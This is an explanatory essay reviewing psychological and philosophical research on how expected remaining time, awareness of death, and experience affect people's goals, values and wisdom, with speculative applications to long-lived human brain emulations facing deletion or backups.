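The two evenings are worth the same when she has 12 years left. With 40 years left, meeting the stranger is worth 24, and with five years left it is worth 6.5. Her age doesn't appear in the formula, so a dying woman of 25 should see her friend, and a woman of 80 who expects another 40 years should meet the stranger.

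Endings other than death can also shorten people's time horizons. Carstensen (2021), in *Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, gives moving away and severe illness as examples. A student in her last week at university may skip a party full of strangers to see her closest friends, even though she expects to live another sixty years.

### Lengthening and shortening the horizon

In the usual test, people imagine they have half an hour free and choose someone to spend it with. They can pick a close relative, a recent acquaintance they seem to have a lot in common with, or an author whose book they have read. Choosing the relative counts as pursuing an emotional goal, and choosing either of the others counts as exploration. Younger adults usually spread their choices fairly evenly, while older adults favour the relative.

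In *Influence of time on social preferences* (1999), Fung, Carstensen and Lutz found that older people lost their preference for familiar company when they imagined an expansive future. Younger and older people both preferred familiar company when they imagined that their time was limited.

Fung and colleagues also studied a real deadline, Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar social partners. Two months before it, younger people did too, but a year after it, younger people no longer did. Because their preference appeared and disappeared within two years, their age can't explain it.

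Anxiety might explain the preference for familiar company, though, because people who feel threatened may want it however much time they have. But anxiety doesn't easily explain why older people became more willing to meet someone new when they imagined a longer future. *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults' Loneliness* reports that younger adults with chronic illnesses also put emotional goals ahead of knowledge, but this may be because they need people they can rely on, rather than because they expect to have less time.

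The time people expect to have left also seems to affect how they want to feel. Jiang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned people to a limited-time or an expanded-time condition, and those in the limited-time condition valued calm more.

The pandemic allowed a larger test. In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) surveyed four separate samples of American adults, two at the first peak in 2020 and two after vaccines had arrived. The table shows how many chose the relative.

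| Survey | Participants | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 254 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 577 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 527 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 490 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The differences between age groups were statistically significant only in 2021, and Jiang and Carstensen conclude that such differences reflect horizons more than age. The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because older adults were also more likely than younger ones to choose the relative in 2020. The gap was about 9 percentage points in 2020, when the two surveys are combined, and about 18 points in 2021. With samples of this size, chance alone would change the gap by at least that much roughly one time in ten.

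The wording of the question also matters, because it described the relative as someone the participant had not seen recently. A young man in lockdown might have chosen his mother because he couldn't visit her, without thinking that his own time was short.

### The preference for positive information

If older people care more about how they feel now, as the theory holds, their attention and memory should favour pleasant things over unpleasant ones more than young people's do. Psychologists call this difference between age groups the positivity effect. Suppose young people remember five of ten pleasant pictures and seven of ten unpleasant ones, while old people remember four of each. This counts as a positivity effect even though the old people show no preference for pleasant pictures, because the young people favour unpleasant ones.

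*Meta-Analysis of the Age-Related Positivity Effect* (Reed, Chan and Mikels, 2014) combined 100 studies with 7,129 participants. Older adults favoured positive information, while younger adults favoured negative information. This difference was larger when people could look at the material however they liked than when researchers told them to memorise or judge it, as one would expect if the difference came from people's own goals.

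The age-related positivity effect is modest, averaging 0.35 standard deviations across 73 data sets with more than 4,000 people. Comparisons with neutral material suggest that most of the difference comes from younger people responding more strongly to negative things, rather than from older people being especially fond of pleasant ones. The effect may not extend to what people choose to do. *Characterizing age related positivity effects* (2018) pooled one laboratory's experiments and found no overall age difference in the emotional situations people selected.

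Other researchers have attributed the effect to decline in the ageing brain. Negative information may be harder to process, so that people with failing abilities avoid it, or ageing may damage the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. If either explanation were right, the people with the most decline should show the largest effect. But Reed and Carstensen describe experiments by Mather and Knight in which older people with good control over their attention showed the effect most clearly. When older participants had to listen for changes in a series of sounds while looking at pictures, the effect reversed, and they remembered relatively more unpleasant pictures than younger people did.

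These results suggest that older people direct their attention towards pleasant things, but they don't show that expecting to have little time left is the reason. People might instead learn over a lifetime that brooding does no good. An emulation with young neurons and no expected end to its life would help to settle this. If it still developed the positivity effect after two hundred years, neither an ageing brain nor the expectation of little time left could be the cause.

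### Short horizons and contentment

Carstensen also uses the theory to explain why older people tend to feel better from day to day than younger people. As they come to expect less time ahead, they put emotional goals first, which makes them feel better. If this explanation is right, people who think they have less time left should feel better than others of the same age.

Researchers usually use a questionnaire to measure people's time horizons, meaning how much time they expect to have left. *Social media use and subjective well-being among older adults*, a 2026 study, quotes some of the statements people rate, including "Many opportunities await me in the future" and "My future seems unlimited". Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the role of perceived time horizons in socioemotional selectivity theory*, report that in several studies people who scored as having shorter horizons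 did not feel better or show a stronger positivity effect, and that in some they felt worse.

The questionnaire may partly explain the evidence against the theory. A depressed man of thirty may see no opportunities ahead even though he expects to live to eighty. His answers would suggest that he expects to have little time left, so his low mood would count against the theory.

Emotionally meaningful goals may not always make people feel good. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed three decades of studies and found that researchers had defined these goals in several ways. The most common definition was a preference for the positive over the negative, but some researchers meant emotional closeness. A woman who gives up her holidays to nurse her dying husband is choosing closeness over pleasure.

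Findings from the pandemic are harder to reconcile with the theory. If the pandemic shortened everyone's horizon, and short horizons improve people's feelings, younger adults should have come to feel as good as older ones. But Carstensen, Shavit and Barnes reported in 2020 that older people still felt better. Younger adults may have lost more, such as jobs and company, or people may need years of practice to turn emotional goals into better feelings. Either explanation could make the theory consistent with the finding, but it would also mean that a short horizon isn't enough to make someone content.

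Carstensen and three colleagues revised the account in *What's time got to do with it?* (2024), proposing that how much people appreciate their time influences their social goals and emotional wellbeing. This could explain why the questionnaire predicts contentment so poorly, since people can know that their time is short without valuing it more. If the proposal is right, people who expected to live for centuries might also benefit emotionally from appreciating their time, provided that they can do so without believing they have little left.

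In *Momentary Savoring in Daily Life in an Adult Life-Span Sample* (2025), Growney, Carstensen and English asked 285 adults six times a day for ten days what they were feeling and whether they were savouring the moment. This measures appreciation better than a single questionnaire does, but because the study didn't change how much time people expected to have left, it can't show whether such a change would make them savour more.

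A 2026 review of emotions at work, *The influence of age on emotion-regulatory strategies, emotional work demands*, found only partial and indirect support for the theory. The studies it covers inferred changes in time horizons from people's ages and did not test those changes directly, and older workers' advantage was sometimes absent or reversed. The link between time horizons and learning looks firmer. Another review, *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context*, found that workers who saw more time ahead were more interested in growth, but the results for social and emotional motives were less consistent.

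### Old monkeys and apes

If people become choosier about their company because they know their time is running out, animals without that knowledge should not. Rosati, Hagberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Social selectivity in aging wild chimpanzees*, using two decades of observations from Uganda. According to Axios' *Study* (2020), they classified the friendships of 21 males aged 15 to 58. Older males had more mutual friendships, while younger ones more often sought out partners who didn't return the interest. The University of New Mexico's *Social Selectivity in Aging Wild Chimpanzees* adds that older males spent more time alone and became less aggressive, but groomed others as much as before.

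Nobody has shown that chimpanzees think about how long they have left. Rosati and colleagues therefore conclude that animals can become socially selective without complex thoughts about the future.

Siracusa, Negron-Del Valle and colleagues (2022), in *Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques*, found a similar pattern in 204 female monkeys on the island of Cayo Santiago. They compared each monkey with herself at different ages, and estimated that a female lost 44 per cent of her grooming partners over eight years. She spent about as much time grooming as before, and about as many monkeys approached her, so others don't seem to have been avoiding her. The deaths of old partners didn't explain the decline either.

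*Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects* (Sadoughi, Mundry and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result in another species, based on 13,270 hours of observing 61 wild female Assamese macaques in Thailand. These monkeys also had fewer partners as they aged, but they groomed less overall, and their preference for favourite partners stayed the same. They seem to have withdrawn from company in general. A shrinking circle of friends is therefore poor evidence of selectivity unless researchers also check how much time goes to the friends who remain.

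Ageing and experience can't explain why people in experiments changed their preferences within minutes of imagining a different future, so the animal studies don't undermine those results. But the animal studies do suggest that having less time left may not be the only reason old people have fewer friends. An old chimpanzee may lack the energy to pursue reluctant partners, or he may have learned which ones return a favour. If tiredness is the cause, an emulation that never aged would keep making friends as before, but if learning is the cause, it might settle into a small circle of trusted friends even with endless time ahead.

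### Open futures, fixed dates and unknown ones

The theory predicts that someone with an open-ended future would keep wanting to learn and meet new people. The best evidence is that older people became more open to unfamiliar company when they imagined an expansive future. But they imagined it briefly, after a lifetime of expecting an ordinary lifespan, and nobody has tested people who have expected to live for centuries. A longer future may also make little difference beyond some point. In the illustration above, a woman with 40 years left already prefers the stranger, so giving her 300 would not change her choice. She would not have to neglect her friends either, since even in June 2021 half of the younger adults chose the relative.

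If an emulation knows that its operator will delete it on a set date, the theory predicts that it will behave like someone with an open future until the date is fairly close. With the same invented numbers, an emulation due for deletion after 300 subjective years would prefer strangers for 288 years and old friends for the last 12. A worker who had happily learned new skills for centuries might suddenly lose interest in training. Calling off the deletion should reverse the change, as the end of the handover period did in Hong Kong. That reversal would suggest that the worker's basic values had not changed.

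Evidence that an approaching end changes people's goals is fairly good, but the exact timing of the change comes only from the invented numbers. The endings researchers have studied also differ from deletion, since people in Hong Kong expected to live through the handover. The theory depends on how much time an emulation believes it has left, and an emulation might not regard deletion as its end if a copy were going to carry on.

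Knowing when it will end may affect how an emulation weighs risks, as well as whose company it chooses. *Motivated to Gain* found that people who knew they were playing the last round of a risky game took more risks and paid more attention to gains than to losses. People who didn't know it was the last round showed no reliable preference for gains. The stakes were small, but if the result applies to emulations, an operator who keeps an emulation's deletion date secret might see no change in its behaviour before the end.

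An emulation that doesn't know when it will end has to judge how likely deletion is. If the risk is the same every year, its expected remaining time doesn't shrink as it ages. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, it can expect another 49 years on average, whether it has lived for ten years or two hundred. At 10 per cent, it can expect only nine. On the earlier numbers, it would prefer new acquaintances at the lower risk and old friends at the higher one, at every age.

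The time it expects to have left could even increase as it gets older. Suppose it starts out thinking that a yearly risk of 2 per cent and one of 10 per cent are equally likely, so it expects 29 more years on average. If it survives for 20 years, it should become about 85 per cent confident that the risk is 2 per cent, and expect another 43 years. According to the theory, it would then become more interested in strangers with age, whereas people become less interested.

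This last prediction has the least evidence. It assumes that people respond to the average time they expect to have, but someone with an even chance of having one more year or fifty might live as though she had only one. The pandemic is the closest test so far of a danger with no fixed date, but it was too short to show how people would live with such a danger for decades.

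## Awareness of death as a source of values and meaning

Expecting to have less time left changes which goals people put first. Some psychologists and philosophers make the larger claim that people would value little or nothing if they did not know they would die. If they are right, an emulation that never aged, and whose operator kept backups, might have trouble caring about anything.

The idea that awareness of death is a source of values and meaning combines three claims that need different evidence, because any one could be true without the others. For example, a man who visits his mother every Sunday may do so because fear of his own death makes him cling to the customs he grew up with. Or he may treasure the visits because he knows there won't be many more. Or perhaps devotion to a mother makes sense only among creatures that can die.

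Bernard Williams thought death gives life meaning only in the sense that an endless life would be meaningless. In the same essay, he mentioned the view of some existentialists that the fear of death gives life its meaning, but he did not adopt it.

### Fear of death and loyalty to one's beliefs

Terror management theory is the main psychological account of how fear of death might support people's values. Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990), in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*, trace it to the writer Ernest Becker. According to the theory, people are intelligent enough to know that they will die, and this knowledge could paralyse them with terror. Cultures reduce the terror by offering a worldview in which people can matter and can outlast death, either literally, as in heaven, or symbolically, for instance through their country. The worldview protects people as long as they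 believe in it and think they meet its standards. Disagreement from others weakens that belief, so reminders of death should make people warmer towards those who share their worldview and harsher towards those who don't.

Psychologists call a reminder of death mortality salience. In one of Greenberg and colleagues' experiments, half of 46 Christian students wrote about what would happen to them as they physically died and what emotions the thought aroused. All the students then read questionnaires that seemed to come from two other students, one Christian and one Jewish, and rated both people, with higher scores being more favourable.

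| | Rating of the Christian | Rating of the Jew |
|---|---|---|
| Reminded of death | 30.3 | 26.5 |
| Not reminded | 27.7 | 28.9 |

Earlier experiments found that people judged a prostitute more harshly after thinking about death. In one of them, described in Macmillan's *Worldview Defense after Mortality Reminders*, the participants were judges. The effect appeared only among people who already disapproved of prostitution, so the reminders of death seemed to strengthen existing values. The reminders did not change participants' mood or physical arousal, which is surprising if terror explains the effect, as terror management theory proposes.

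In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments of this kind. The average correlation between receiving a reminder of death and defending one's beliefs or self-esteem was 0.35, equivalent to a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Even an effect that large would not show that values depend on the fear of death. Both groups in these experiments know they will die and differ only in whether they have just been thinking about it. Nobody has measured the values of people who believed they would never die.

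Comparing people who fear death a lot with people who fear it less comes a little closer. Jost, Stern and colleagues reviewed 134 samples with 369,525 people in *The Politics of Fear* (2017) and found no reliable link between fear of death and political conservatism. Reminders of death had a small effect, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.13. A defender of the theory could answer that fear of death should make liberals more committed to liberalism, which would hide any overall link with conservatism.

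### An attempt to repeat the experiment in 21 laboratories

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes the largest attempt to repeat the standard experiment. More than 2,200 Americans in 21 laboratories wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. The organisers split the laboratories at random to test whether expertise made a difference. Half designed their own version from the published article, and the others followed a procedure that drew on extensive advice from several of the original researchers. Neither group found that writing about death strengthened the preference for the pro-American writer.

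Lakens (2022) gives the main published result, from 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories. Participants who had written about death preferred the pro-American author more than the others did, by 0.07 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

Armand Chatard and two other researchers, one of them a founder of the theory, objected that the original plan required at least 40 people in each condition. When they included only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then analysed the data under 45 sets of rules about whom to include (*Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*). For each set, they calculated the ratio between the probability of the results if there was no effect and their probability if there was the same positive effect in every laboratory. A ratio of 5 means that the results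 were five times as probable if there was no effect, and a ratio below 1 favours an effect.

| People included | Number | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | Ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with usable answers | 2,211 | 0.01 | 10.3 |
| The organisers' main analysis | 1,544 | 0.02 | 5.4 |
| Larger laboratories that took expert advice | 699 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| The same, only white participants born in the US | 378 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
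| The same, only those who also identified strongly with America | 225 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The defenders had a reason to narrow the sample, since a pro-American essay should comfort only people who feel American. But the last row keeps only about a tenth of the participants, and the effect there could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.49, so it can't settle the matter. Hoogeveen and colleagues also calculated a broader ratio for each of the 45 sets of rules, allowing for an effect that either differs between laboratories or is the same in all of them. This ratio favoured no effect under 43 sets, and favoured an effect under the other two by only 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1.

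The timing may also have mattered. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election. At least one of the original authors had said they would not run the study at that time. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates, but they think its supporters now need to demonstrate it in a study with predictions and analyses fixed in advance.

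Another possibility is that the reminder is too weak. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had students in 11 countries write about either death or dental pain. Some then completed 25 word fragments, such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Six of the fragments had a death-related answer, and students who had written about death gave only 0.17 more such answers on average, so the task brought death to mind only slightly. The study did not test whether the students' values changed.

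Rife and colleagues' results also contradict the theory's prediction about timing. Its supporters have argued that people suppress thoughts of death at first, so the effects of a reminder should emerge after a delay. The students produced more death-related words without a delay.

### Missing failures

The 2010 average is too high if researchers published the studies that found an effect and not the ones that didn't. Some early studies had as few as 17 participants. With 16 people in each of two conditions, a difference must reach about 0.72 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.37, a study of that size would find a significant difference about one time in six, and each significant result would be at least 0.72, nearly twice the true difference.

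Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022) estimates that only 14 per cent of all the tests researchers ran, including unpublished ones, would have been significant. This limits the share of significant results that could be false positives. Suppose researchers ran 1,000 tests and 140 were significant. The number of false positives is highest if every test of a real effect was significant. In that case, about 95 tests examined real effects, and 5 per cent of the other 905, or about 45, were significant by chance. At most, then, 32 per cent of the significant results were false positives. The estimate of 14 per cent is uncertain, and this maximum could be as high as 71 per cent. A computer also collected every test in each article, including minor ones, so the figure is only a rough guide to the main findings.

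Correcting for publication bias can remove the apparent effect of death reminders. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 before correction and between −0.36 and 0.15 afterwards, depending on the correction method.

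The broadest review is Chen, Benjamin and colleagues' *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), which covers between 643 and 825 studies. Its statistical methods often gave conflicting answers. The review concludes that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most had too few participants and many individual findings may be spurious. It advises researchers to follow expert guidance strictly and to plan for a correlation of 0.18, or about 0.37 standard deviations, which is half the 2010 figure but more than twice the top of the range from the 21 laboratories. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher and suggests that the review may be the end of the theory.

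Smaller attempts to repeat the effect have also failed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports experiments on patriotism with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, found no sign that thinking about death made 128 volunteers prefer an essay that set humans apart from animals. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report further failures.

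Reminders of death may therefore sometimes make some people defend their beliefs a little more, but nobody can reliably predict when. This evidence is far too weak to show that fear of death keeps values stable. An emulation that stopped fearing death might change its values for other reasons, but these experiments are not good evidence that losing the fear would weaken those values.

### Whether an ending makes things precious

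People might value life more because it is limited, even if they don't fear its end. In 2012 Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth reported an experiment in which people tasted five chocolates one at a time. Those told that the fifth was the last enjoyed it more than those told only that it was the next.

In 2008, Jaime Kurtz found something similar over a longer period. She asked students who were about to graduate to write about their time at college, telling some that graduation was very close and others that it was still some way off. Over the following two weeks, the students who thought of it as close became happier and took part in more college activities.

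In both experiments, something other than life was ending. An emulation could have such endings without dying, for instance if it lived in one virtual city for five years and then left for good. The effect also seems to depend on how near the ending feels. A healthy woman of twenty can expect about 20,000 more days and seldom treats any of them as precious, so she would lose little of this kind of appreciation if she could expect 100,000.

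Evidence from people who have come close to death is more limited. The review *Applying terror management theory to patients with life-threatening illness* describes interviews by Little and Sayers with 17 cancer survivors and three partners or carers. People who thought of death as a fate everyone shares looked to others for validation, while those who thought about their own death turned inward. This suggests a real threat may affect people differently than a writing task does, but the group was too small to show how common either response is.

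Many people say that a serious illness or a narrow escape taught them what matters. They may be sincere but wrong about how much they have changed. In a 2009 study, Patricia Frazier and colleagues questioned students before and after a traumatic event. How much the students thought they had grown was largely unrelated to how much their answers had changed. A man who survives a car crash may say he now puts his family first, yet spend as many evenings at the office as before.

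If a narrow escape changes people, it might do so by showing them how easily they could lose what they have. Someone whose house nearly burns down may come to value it more without thinking that she would value it less if houses lasted forever.

### Values that might need death

In a 1989 essay on the Roman poet Lucretius, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that many human virtues would make no sense for beings like the Greek gods. A god who can't die risks nothing in battle, so he can't be brave. Parents whose children are never in danger don't need to protect them, and generosity matters less if nobody can starve.

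By the time she wrote *The Damage of Death* (2013), Nussbaum had come to doubt this argument. The Greek myths themselves contain a counterexample. The immortal Prometheus helped human beings against Zeus's will, and Zeus chained him to a rock, where an eagle ate his liver every day and it grew back every night. Helping them seems to have taken courage, even though the punishment couldn't kill him.

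Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), gives a more general argument. In outline, it has five steps:

1. People understand a life as a series of stages, such as childhood and old age, and what they want and admire depends on the stage.
2. They value health, safety and much else because they face illness, injury, loss and danger, and death lies behind all of these.
3. To value things, people must treat some as more important than others, and they have to do this because their time is limited.
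4. A being that couldn't die would have no such stages, no such dangers and no shortage of time.
5. It would therefore have little reason to value things as people do, and its existence would hardly count as a human life.

Scheffler doubts that an immortal being would have values at all. His argument is therefore different from Williams's argument about boredom, in which an immortal woman has values but uses them up.

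The step about stages depends more on ageing than on death. A woman who stopped ageing at thirty would never grow old, even if she died in an accident at ninety. She could still pass from apprentice to master, or from newcomer to old friend, and start again in another trade or city. Losing old age would change what she valued but wouldn't obviously leave her with nothing to value.

The step about danger in Scheffler's argument fails for anyone who can be hurt without dying. A toothache is bad for anyone who feels it, and few people go to the dentist because they fear death. The same example counts against Scheffler's possible reply that people understand injury partly as a step towards death, so an immortal would understand it differently. Immortals could also lose friends through quarrels, or lose a child's trust.

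Scarcity of time is the hardest part of the argument to answer. With endless time, someone who wanted to learn both the violin and Greek could put off either for a century. But she still couldn't attend two weddings on the same afternoon, and her daughter would be six only once. The deaths of other people would also force her to choose, because she would have to visit mortal friends while they were still alive.

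Such losses create more urgency when opportunities disappear quickly. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother, and each calendar year there is a 3 per cent chance that reconciliation will become impossible. If she waits ten years, the risk is about 26 per cent. An emulation running 100 times faster than she does could wait ten of its own years at a risk of only 0.3 per cent. Mortal friends in the outside world would therefore give a fast emulation little reason to hurry. The urgency would have to come from other emulations running at its own speed, whose plans and friendships could change while it hesitated.

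An emulation would also begin with the values of a person who had expected to die. Even if beings that had never known death could not have acquired the idea of courage, a copied firefighter would already have it. Whether she would still have it after 300 years is a psychological question outside the scope of Scheffler's argument.

In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), the physician and bioethicist Leon Kass argues that people take life seriously because their time is limited, and that only mortals can give their lives for something. Backups would change what an emulation could give. An emulation saved once every calendar day and running at a speed-up of 100 would lose at most 100 subjective days if destroyed, provided that the restored copy counts as the same person. If it risked destruction to rescue another emulation, it would show some bravery, but less than a firefighter who might lose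 forty years.

### Being unable to die and not growing old

These arguments are about beings that can't die, and an emulation that didn't age would not be one of them.

| | Grows old | Can suffer harm | Can die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emulation without ageing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prometheus | No | Yes | No |
| Being that nothing can affect | No | No | No |

Scheffler's argument is most convincing for the being in the last row, which has nothing to protect and faces no threat from anyone. Hans Jonas similarly connects value with vulnerability in *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992). He argues that a living thing has to keep working to stay alive, and that its existence can matter to it because it could cease to exist. An emulation doesn't need to eat, but it would have a comparable reason for concern if its survival depended on someone continuing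 to pay for the computer it runs on.

Anderson's master's thesis in philosophy, *Death and Value Reignition* (2014), reserves the word "immortal" for beings that can't die under any circumstances. By this standard, many gods of mythology are mortal, since Osiris and Adonis both die. So is a person whose mind runs on a computer, because someone could destroy the machine. Anderson thinks that people who live very long will probably lose all their categorical desires eventually. But he thinks they can recover these desires as long as they can die, because the sense that time is running out can make old aims matter again. He therefore holds that a life of 100 million years could go well but an endless one could not.

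This relies heavily on a distant ending. If someone loses interest in everything after 500 years and has 99,999,500 left, she could not feel that time was running out. A risk of sudden destruction might motivate her more, but then the possibility of death would be helping her, rather than the limit on her life.

Death can remain possible without being certain. Suppose an emulation has a 10 per cent chance of destruction in its first century, and better backups halve the risk again every century after that. It would never be completely safe, yet it would have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving forever. It would always have something to fear and a reason to protect itself, as in Scheffler's second step, but it could not assume that its time was limited, which his third step requires.

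## Whether experience makes people wiser or morally better

Most people expect wisdom to come with age, so they might expect a mind that had lived for three centuries to be very wise. Psychologists have tested whether people become wiser with age over ordinary lifetimes, with mixed results. By wisdom they mean good judgement about difficult problems in life. Wisdom in this sense differs from moral judgement, which concerns what is right, and from behaving well. For example, a family judge could give excellent advice about marriage and reason carefully about justice but still cheat on his taxes.

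### How psychologists measure wisdom

*Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the conduct and meaning of life. In its method, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, people hear a problem about an invented person and think aloud about it. Trained judges score each answer from 1 to 7 on five criteria. In one problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. A low-scoring answer called the idea crazy and said someone had to tell her it was impossible. A high-scoring answer said marriage at 15 is usually a bad idea, but considered what might make her case unusual.

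| Criterion | What it rewards | What fits it in the high-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowing about people and how lives go | Marriage at 15 is not usually a good thing |
| Procedural knowledge | Knowing how to give advice and handle decisions | One has to think about how to talk to her and how she feels |
| Lifespan contextualism | Considering a person's circumstances, past and future | She may be terminally ill, or have just lost her parents |
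| Relativism of values | Tolerating values other than one's own | She may have grown up with different values |
| Uncertainty | Recognising and managing what one can't know | The average case may not fit hers |

Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for instance above 5 on each. They know little about whether people who give such answers also manage their own lives well.

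Other researchers use questionnaires in which people rate their own wisdom. Grossmann (2012) points out in *Getting Wisdom* that wisdom is supposed to include knowing one's limits, so a wise person may rate themselves lower than a foolish person does.

Grossmann scored people's reasoning about conflicts. In one story, Kyrgyz immigrants in Tajikistan want to keep their customs and the Tajiks want them to assimilate. Participants said what they thought would happen next and why. Coders who didn't know the participants' ages rated how far each one considered several perspectives, expected change, allowed for different outcomes, admitted uncertainty, looked for a compromise and predicted a resolution. One participant scored high on considering perspectives for noting that immigrants might be upset to see their children grow up differently from how they would have at home. Another, who said that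 newcomers should learn the language or get out, scored low on admitting uncertainty.

Professional counsellors and wisdom researchers endorsed this scoring, but it is still debatable whether predicting a resolution should count as wise, since some conflicts don't end well and a good judge would predict that.

### Whether older people score higher

Baltes and Staudinger combined four studies of 533 people aged 20 to 89 and found no relation between age and wisdom from about 25 to 75, though scores may fall after that. Other research by their group found that most of the growth in wisdom before adulthood comes between 15 and 25.

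In contrast, *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010) used Grossmann's stories with a random sample of Michigan adults and found that the oldest group reasoned most wisely. *Aging and Wisdom* (Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi, 2012) then compared 225 Americans with 186 Japanese, all aged 25 to 75. Older people gave longer answers, which tend to score higher, so the researchers controlled for length. The table shows the correlation between age and wise reasoning.

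| | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between groups | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Conflicts between individuals | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Wisdom scores rose with age among Americans but not among the Japanese, which suggests that living longer is not enough to make people wiser. Young Japanese already scored higher than young Americans, and Grossmann and colleagues suggest that the Japanese learn early to keep the peace and prevent quarrels. Americans may have more open conflicts and keep learning from them. If so, wisdom depends on how many conflicts people experience rather than how long they live.

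The American result also seems to depend on whether people are reasoning about their own conflicts or someone else's. *Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on economic and social decisions, describes a later study by Grossmann and Ethan Kross that found no age difference in how wisely Americans reasoned about personal conflicts. Both younger and older participants reasoned more wisely about other people's problems than about their own.

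Older people also don't seem to be better at working out what someone is thinking. In *The ageing of the social mind*, people watched a short video of someone describing an event in their own life, then answered questions about the speaker's thoughts. Younger adults did better on these questions and on plain questions of fact about the story, so the cause may be a general decline rather than a loss of insight into people.

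Two reviews of the field give different impressions of whether older people are wiser. *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning* (Darboh, 2023) combined 52 studies and found that older people scored higher, especially on wisdom about life in general rather than insight into themselves. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022) looked for traits that correlated with wisdom in both questionnaires and scored answers, and found openness to experience and wellbeing, but not age. In Darboh's own sample of 344 adults, older participants rated themselves wiser but did no better on the Berlin problems.

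The shape of the age curve may explain some of this. According to *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving*, a 2024 review, the curve differs between measures, and wisdom peaks at about age 40 to 60 on three of them. If scores rise from age 20 to 50 and fall back by 80, the correlation with age is close to zero, even though people have changed a good deal.

Almost all of this evidence compares people of different ages. Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom*, instead surveyed the same 719 Chinese first-year students three times, and their scores rose steadily. But the Berlin group also found growth at that age, so these scores don't show whether anyone becomes wiser between 40 and 70.

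### Moral judgement in adults

The psychologist Jean Piaget found that children under about 10 treat rules as fixed and handed down by adults or God, while older children take a more relative view (Crain, 1985, *Theories of Development*). Lawrence Kohlberg extended this work to adolescents and adults, whom he regarded as able to form and revise their own moral judgements (Snarey and Samuelson, 2021).

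In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife, and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg sorted people's reasons, rather than their verdicts, into six stages. At the lowest two, people think about punishment and their own advantage, so they might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. At the middle two, they think about being a good husband or upholding the law. At the highest two, they appeal to rights and principles that laws ought to serve.

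In 1983 Anne Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues reported on 58 American boys they had interviewed every three or four years for twenty years. The boys moved up through the stages of moral reasoning without skipping any, and seldom moved back. Few reached the fifth stage, and the researchers stopped scoring the sixth for lack of examples. The study is good evidence that moral reasoning develops in a regular order, but the oldest participants were only about 36 when it ended.

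Later studies of adults mostly used a questionnaire by James Rest, in which people rate the importance of ready-made arguments. Education predicted scores better than age did, and scores tended to level off once people left education. An emulation that stopped studying at thirty might therefore reason about justice in much the same way two centuries later. Moreover, a higher stage is an improvement only if Kohlberg was right about what good moral reasoning is. Carol Gilligan, for example, objected that his stages undervalue care for particular people.

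Sacrificial dilemmas test people's moral judgments rather than their reasons for them. For example, people might judge whether it is right to push a man in front of a runaway tram to save five others. Simon McNair and colleagues reported in 2019 that older adults were less willing than younger adults to accept such sacrifices. A utilitarian, who thinks the best action is the one with the best overall results, would have to count this as a decline with age, while someone who thinks it is wrong to use people as means would count it as progress.

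In 2018 Ivar Hannikainen, Edouard Machery and Fiery Cushman also found that younger people accept sacrificing one person to save others more readily than older people do. They then put several dilemmas to a group who had answered them eight years before, and on average the group's verdicts hadn't changed. But a new sample accepted sacrifice more readily than people of the same age had in the past. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from when people were born, rather than from growing older.

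### Whether thinking about ethics improves behaviour

Professional ethicists spend decades thinking about right and wrong, so their behavior is a rough test of how long reflection affects conduct. In 2014 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey of ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects. It covered topics such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some of the answers against records or direct tests. The ethicists had stricter views on some questions, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups in any area.

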